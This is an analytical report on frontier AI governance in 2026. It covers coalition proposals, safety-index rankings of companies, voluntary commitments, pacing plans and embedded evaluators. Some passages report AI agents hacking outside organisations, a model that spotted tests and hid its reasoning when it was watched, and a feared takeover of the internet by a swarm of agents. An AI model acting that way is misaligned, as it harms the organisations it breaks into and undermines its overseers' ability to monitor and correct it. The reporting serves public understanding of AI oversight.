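Norway and Finland issued a joint statement in September 2026, published by the President of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the UAE's foreign minister. They call for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible international institution that would bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

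The call sets no thresholds, and the US and China didn't sign it. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on. He would rather the EU and the US enforced existing laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports.

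In Paris in November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It commits them to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. This could make careless developers easier to spot, but the declaration too is voluntary.

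Some campaigners want a coalition that can punish countries for building superintelligence. Their treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people, a threshold the EU and India could roughly meet together. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and refuse AI services from outsiders, then impose sanctions and embargoes if a country kept trying to build superintelligence. As the coalition grew, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining.

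Such a coalition probably wouldn't hold together, because Washington could pressure its members one at a time. When trade talks with Canada collapsed in August, the US put a 50 percent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods. Canada responded with matching tariffs, as GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* recounts, but a smaller or more dependent country might have given in.

The coalition's strongest leverage would be the supply of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of these chips, South Korea supplies most of their high-speed memory, and Japan provides essential materials. If these suppliers withheld their products, every leading developer would have to slow down, including those that ignore safety rules. Winter-Levy finds that this leverage is useful in almost any future, though mainly for keeping access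 to the best models.

Using it to slow the race would be much harder. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the US for their defence, ASML's machines contain American parts, and all four economies profit from the AI boom. Of the four, only the Netherlands signed the September call.

Another plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a treaty led by the US and China, because no limit would work without them. By contrast, Forethought, a research group, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the US beat China and to use the US's need for their help as leverage. That might protect the allies' share of the benefits, but it would also speed up American AI development.

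The *Digital swing states* article suggests that a bloc could threaten to switch to open-weight models if the US restricted access to its best ones. The threat is credible only while open models are nearly as good, and its aim would be better access, not safer AI. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers are more likely to succeed when they focus on narrow issues and avoid confronting the US and China directly. If she is right, they have a better chance of getting shared tests and incident reports than a limit on the speed of AI development.

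## Does the type of actor predict its safety practice?

If a company's mission, owners or place in the race affects how careful it is, companies of different types should score differently when outsiders compare their safety work. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies.

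### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, and stopped collecting on June 3, 2026. The experts then graded the areas they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. Counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, the institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

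| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
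| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people in ability. The reviewers found that even the three best companies had no explicit strategy for this. The same three tied at C+ in risk assessment and shared some gaps. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, or an independent review of its own safety tests.

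"Current harms" comes closest to measuring results, since it includes real incidents and how models behave on safety benchmarks. It is also the only area in which the three Chinese developers did better on average than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Scandals at Meta and xAI explain part of this. The reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, and the sexualised images people made with xAI's Grok. Chinese rules on what a chatbot must refuse may also have helped the Chinese developers.

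### Ratings of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

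The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75 percent but the median company scored 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they aren't independent. Stelling and colleagues produced their scores at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose list of indicators the Future of Life Institute also used for its framework grades. Their scores also date from before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. And a company could behave badly even if its written framework scores well.

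### Research, testers and incident reports

Published research is a more direct measure of safety investment. The Future of Life Institute counted the technical papers relevant to extreme risks that nine companies published from 2023 to May 2026, extending a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four. The other four companies published none. In 2023, Google DeepMind led with 13, ahead of Anthropic with seven and OpenAI with two, so a company doesn't need a special legal structure to do this work. The count doesn't adjust for the quality of the papers or the size of the companies.

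Staff and computing power are harder to compare. The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this research never got close to that share.

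Companies also differ in what they publish about their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reported at least one test for deception or misalignment in their flagship models. All of these except xAI also reported how well the model could do AI research. The institute found neither kind of test in the other four companies' documents. Even companies that publish such reports sometimes do so late, as Google and xAI did in 2025.

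Only four companies named outside organisations that tested their flagship model, or helped to assess it, before release. Anthropic named one for Claude Opus 4.7, Google DeepMind three, OpenAI five and Meta eight. One of Meta's eight was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a large stake in 2025, so the count somewhat overstates Meta's independent testing. Meta still did better than OpenAI on timing, because its outside tests finished before most of its staff could use the model, while OpenAI's finished afterwards. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks.

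The institute listed nine reports by OpenAI since February 2024 about people misusing its models, three by Anthropic and one by Google, but found none by xAI or Mistral. Yet OpenAI said it had no written policy of telling outside authorities when a model exceeded the company's limit for acceptable risk, while Z.ai said it had one.

### Promises kept and broken

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

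The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to explain how. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. The scores also don't show whether a company would have done the same things without signing.

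The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon have neither a safety mission like Anthropic's nor a leading model of their own. Money seems a better explanation for their scores, since a rich company can afford the staff to test models and write reports. But money isn't enough, because Apple is also rich and scored lower. Nationality doesn't explain much here either, since Apple and OpenAI are both American.

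Companies made a second set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted in September 2024 that three leading companies had published theirs and 13 more had signalled they would by February 2025. By December 2025 there were 12 frameworks, when there should have been at least 16.

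Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed the Seoul commitments, and five of the seven had a safety framework by June 2026. The other two, Z.ai and Mistral, were by then more than a year late. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't signed and had no framework, though DeepSeek has since published its policy on releasing weights.

Promises about pacing have fared worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had promised in some form to stop if a model became too dangerous, but the institute found that all four had weakened or dropped the promise by June 2026. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would put such a model on hold. In the second, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and later versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced a rule to stop development at its highest risk level with one to continue with safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from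 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting alternative.

Two of these four companies have a safety mission and two belong to large technology groups. So a company's type partly predicts how much it invests in safety, but it hasn't predicted whether the company keeps a promise to stop.

A company can even improve its record by dropping a promise that is hard to keep. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, which no longer promises a pause. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said its work was still in progress.

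### Which difference fits the ranking best?

The next table groups the results by type of actor. It leaves out states, which the institute doesn't grade.

| Type | Company | Index score | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Outside organisations named before release | Framework by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mission | Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 1 | Yes |
| Safety mission | OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | 5 | Yes |
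| Large technology group | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | 3 | Yes |
| Large technology group | Meta | 1.32 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Large technology group | xAI | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Chinese developer | Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Chinese developer | Alibaba | 0.87 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Chinese developer | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Open-weight developer outside China | Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | No |

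The two companies with a safety mission average 2.47, the three in large technology groups 1.33 and the three Chinese developers 0.74. But among those in large technology groups, Google DeepMind scores three times as high as xAI, so belonging to such a group is a poor predictor of a company's safety practice.

One way to compare the possible explanations is to count how many pairs of companies each one ranks correctly on the index. For example, six of the nine companies kept their flagship model's weights private and three published them, which makes 18 pairs of one closed and one open developer. The closed developer has the higher score in 16 of those pairs, compared with about nine expected by chance.

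| Difference | Companies expected to score higher | Pairs that fit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Anthropic and OpenAI | 14 of 14 | None |
| Race position | The three leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 18 of 18 | None |
| Country | The five American-owned developers | 18 of 20 | Z.ai and Alibaba beat xAI |
| Openness | The six with closed flagship models | 16 of 18 | Z.ai beats Alibaba and xAI |
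| Ownership | The six that no single person controls | 13 of 18 | Meta beats Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral; xAI and DeepSeek beat Mistral |

Mission and race position both fit the scores perfectly, and with only nine companies it is hard to separate their effects. Google DeepMind has no body charged with protecting a mission, yet its score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. That favours race position as the explanation, although DeepMind's founders also worried about AGI from the start, and some of that concern may have persisted within Google.

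xAI offers another clue. Musk founded it after years of warnings, and it was legally a benefit corporation until May 2024, when it quietly gave up that status. If xAI counts as a company with a safety mission, then mission no longer fits perfectly, because Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba all beat it. Its low score does fit its position, since xAI was still well behind the leaders in the spring, though it had nearly caught up by September. If being near the front makes developers more careful, xAI's grade should rise in the next index.

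However, the lead itself may not cause the difference. The leaders also have stronger models to test, more business customers and more journalists watching them. The index doesn't include the most helpful case, a company that has a strong safety mission but is far behind. Safe Superintelligence might qualify, but it has no product to grade.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither changed its country or the person in control. The reviewers noticed that Meta had paid more attention to catastrophic risk since it changed its AI leadership in 2025. Meta had also become more competitive by the spring, so its rise too is consistent with race position, but a fixed label like "large technology group" can't explain it.

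One of the two exceptions to the openness pattern is tiny, since Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba. A company's country also predicts its score well, but strict rules at home don't seem to be the reason. The one European company in the index came last, even though Europe has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

### Disclosure, opinion and law

The ranking also matches whether companies answered the institute's survey. The five that answered took the first five places, so they ranked higher in all 20 pairings with companies that did not. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and its rank fell.

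Answering the index's questions helps a company because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and because the answers give the reviewers evidence they couldn't find elsewhere. A company that doesn't answer may be careless, or it may just be private. The index therefore measures safety and openness to questions together, and nobody outside the companies can fully separate the two.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators. One rewards companies for stopping users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

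Incident counts can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company that looks harder for problems finds more of them. Mowshowitz says that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often embarrass the companies that publish them. He doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Nine misuse reports from OpenAI and none from xAI are therefore not evidence that people misuse OpenAI's models more.

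The graders' own opinions may also affect the grades. The Future of Life Institute promotes an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one indicator records whether a company has endorsed it. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign it. One reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published. Strict reviewers probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking, but reviewers who scrutinise some companies more than others could change it. The reviewers explicitly marked down only Anthropic for military work, although five other companies in the index also seek defence contracts.

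The law may now prompt some of the safety practices that a company's mission once did. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its reviewers thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek failed under the same rules, so regulation can't fully explain the results in China. In the United States, Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. A rating based on the legal document might reflect California's requirements more than Anthropic's own choices.

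Work that goes beyond what these laws require is a better guide to what companies choose to do. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic pays outside researchers to spend four months on safety questions. The institute found no comparable funding at the other six companies. These three companies also lead the overall ranking, although the funding costs them little.

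## Who has agreed to slow down, and on what terms?

By June 2026, the four developers that had promised to stop if a model became too dangerous had all weakened or dropped the promise. Three months later, several of their leaders said the whole industry should slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed some of their work on new models, but no frontier developer has accepted a limit on its pace that anyone outside the company can enforce.

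### The summer's hacks and the September essay

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Other developers then reported break-ins by their own models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported on August 5 that a Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

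OpenAI was the first to slow down. In August it halted the training of an advanced model over security and alignment concerns, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). About three weeks later, on September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that, in his judgment, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet within six to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

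His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team ongoing access, close to an employee's, so that the team can check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
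3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the risk of secret cheating.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. The second is legally awkward, because competitors that agree to develop their products more slowly may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants governments to help arrange the talks and grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

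Amodei prefers checkpoints and didn't propose halting training. When a model reaches a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that the model has particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Developers would use the extra time to tighten their monitoring and test environments, improve alignment and testing, and study what happens inside their models.

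### What the endorsements promised

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis expressed support as well. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research itself was unlikely to slow down and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

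Musk's version is much weaker than pacing, because a company that holds back a model can still use it to build the next one. Capabilities may therefore grow as fast as before while outsiders see less of them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Altman's only specific promise was to accept evaluators, the least demanding of the three steps.

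### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

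1. Technical controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack anything by accident.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the reports.

All four layers are investments in safety. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop stronger models, and it sets no penalty for ignoring the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super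 intelligence’ accord*.

The board committee will probably matter least at Meta and SpaceX, because a single man at each company controls the votes that elect the board. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, which is much weaker than calling for a slowdown.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but didn't sign. Neither did Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, or two executives from the defence software company Palantir. Nadella's missing signature doesn't mean much, since in July he had endorsed Hassabis's stricter plan for a standards body.

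### Did the evaluators get in?

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

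Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic apparently accepted less control during the talks.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

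Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, as does OpenAI. METR's team of six is also small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares them with the examiners at large banks, who work in larger teams, rotate their staff and have decades of practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

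Anthropic has kept a good part of its promise, but only for one team. Mowshowitz thinks the companies, including OpenAI, have given less access than they promised. The excluded material could matter, because information a company considers a trade secret can help an evaluator judge how risky a model is.

Evaluators are useful for pacing mainly because they can check whether a company that claims to have slowed down really has. They don't slow a company down by themselves.

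### Anthropic's second essay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains what each would require:

1. **Risk assessments** before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before it sells it.
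2. **Testing and audits** by government agencies or licensed outsiders, who could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators** at frontier developers.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement**, in the form of a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier**, by letting a regulator block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards aren't good enough.

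The last two would limit speed directly. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the new law to protect developers from lawsuits.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says the delay of at least six weeks is mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted it. The company will extend the delay if this work isn't good enough by January.

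Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to La Nación, the company has also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Postponing pretraining slows the growth of capabilities. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse and costs Anthropic sales, but Anthropic can keep developing stronger models in the meantime. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety slows capabilities a little and gets more safety work done.

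### How much does a 14-day wait slow anyone down?

Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of its proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

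Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the extra work the new one would have let them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model lets them work 20 percent faster. They would lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace during a 14-day wait, and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If the new model made research five times as fast, they would lose 56 days of work during a 14-day wait, and almost a year during a 90-day wait.

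The 14-day wait is probably a very light restraint for now, but the rule gets stricter as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, but Amodei says today's AI can't yet build its own successor without people.

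The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up about half of it.

Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway.

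There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. METR's staff may also be able to check the start date from inside the company. But neither the prospectus nor the start date would show when Anthropic would have been ready to start the run without the new safety standard.

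### OpenAI's rival proposal

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

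OpenAI suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its perplexity figures on its own private code, so nobody else can check them.

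The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. Amodei wants a law and an agency that can block a model. OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What the companies did in the meantime

OpenAI's proposal is vague, but the company has slowed down repeatedly. OpenAI says that after the August halt, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes this pause as a real competitive disadvantage. On September 28, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

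These delays didn't always settle the doubts that prompted them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The researchers who tested Astra found that it recognised tests about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

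Google sped up, launching four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, although one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". xAI went from Grok 4.6 at the start of September to Grok 4.8 by December, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by then. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale.

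All the promises in the table are voluntary, and the companies that made them can change them.

| Company | What its leaders say about slowing down | What it has promised | Known delays for safety, August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The law should limit speed | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait, the accord's controls, and delays in a few situations set out in its scaling policy | Next pretraining run postponed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models on hold |
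| OpenAI | Developers should agree on limits | Embedded evaluators, the accord's controls, and publication of its perplexity figures | Training halted in August and paused in September; GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout stopped |
| Google | Hassabis supports pacing | The accord's controls | None |
| xAI | Musk agrees with Amodei but doubts that research will slow | The accord's controls | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg calls the accord a starting point | The accord's controls | None |
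| Microsoft | Nadella backed a standards body but didn't sign the accord | To pause if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, under its 2025 framework | None |

The two companies that have slowed down are the two founded with a safety mission, but both were also at or near the front when they did it. A leader risks less by waiting, so we can't tell from this whether mission or position matters more. Google's behaviour suggests that leading isn't enough to make a company slow down, since it took first place on one index in October and kept going.

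### Why did they call for a slowdown?

If the executives were simply responding to new evidence of danger, we would expect them to delay work even when it hurts them, and the companies with the worst incidents to delay the most. OpenAI fits this well, since its agents caused the most serious incident and it halted training before Amodei had published anything. Anthropic partly fits, since it postponed a training run and warned investors that safety measures could make it fall behind competitors. Google doesn't fit, because it had break-ins of its own and then released models faster.

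**Fear of harsher laws** should lead companies to offer voluntary standards and ask Congress to stop the states from going further. The accord seems to fit that pattern, as does OpenAI's proposal, which gives governments no specific role. Amodei's proposal doesn't, because he wants an agency that could block his own company's models and opposes a federal law that would override most state rules.

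If **commercial advantage** were the motive, companies would delay things that customers don't see and support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic fits this pattern, pointing out that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on time. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7 percent on the morning of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little effect. On the other hand, the hold on new releases could reduce Anthropic's sales, and thresholds for the most capable models would restrict Anthropic before Meta. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, before any of these essays, and Amodei thinks it lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

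If companies are responding to **public pressure**, we would expect visible promises soon after bad news and less effort once people stop watching. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before the first essay, and most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. The evaluators' experience partly fits this pattern, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised generous access while the subject was in the news, then bargained over what the evaluators could publish.

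Evidence of danger probably best explains why Anthropic and OpenAI delayed anything, but commercial interest better explains what they chose to delay, since both kept selling new models while training runs were on hold. If competitors pull ahead and Anthropic still extends its delay in January because its security isn't ready, it will be hard to call the delay a marketing exercise.

### Would pacing help China or protect the leaders?

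Trump mainly objects that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. Amodei replies that the American lead, though rarely more than six to 12 months, leaves room for reasonable precautions. He adds that the US government has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills that aim to do this, including one on chip security.

When Anthropic waits alone, the American lead over China hardly changes, because Google and OpenAI carry on. The objection that waiting helps China catch up is stronger against a shared limit. If every American developer stopped for six weeks and China's didn't, the US would lose about a fifth of a lead of six or seven months, and five such delays would use up all of it. Chip controls might restore some of that time, but nobody knows how much.

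Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues in a passage quoted by Freedom Bunker that rules for frontier AI would let large developers, which can afford many lawyers, write the terms and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

The first complaint is the usual charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei's plan is less open to it than a private standards body would be. A waiting period burdens a company at the frontier more than a startup nowhere near it. But a close follower would also have to wait once it crossed the threshold, which would make it harder for it to overtake the leader. Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger. An agency that can block a model for safety reasons could also block one because its developer had annoyed the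 president, which is a realistic fear given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Is pacing nowhere near enough?

Other critics think developers should stop building superintelligence altogether. A 14-day wait and a six-week delay are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei himself said could greatly reduce the risk. If the main problem is competition, Gan's simulation suggests that one company can't solve it by waiting.

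Amodei still rejects a pause. He cites the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's choice with a rough calculation suggesting that quitting the race alone would make a good outcome less likely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI first and 60 percent if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 67 percent if it stays in the race and 60 percent if it quits.

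But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't affect how carefully the others work. If its departure let them slow down enough to raise their chance of success above 67 percent, quitting would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic is a much safer developer than the others, which is easier for people at Anthropic to believe than for anyone else.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. In January 2026, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that he would favour a pause if all his competitors paused too. His fear of authoritarian states wouldn't apply to a pause that included them, so if he now opposes even a universal pause, his reasons must be AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely.
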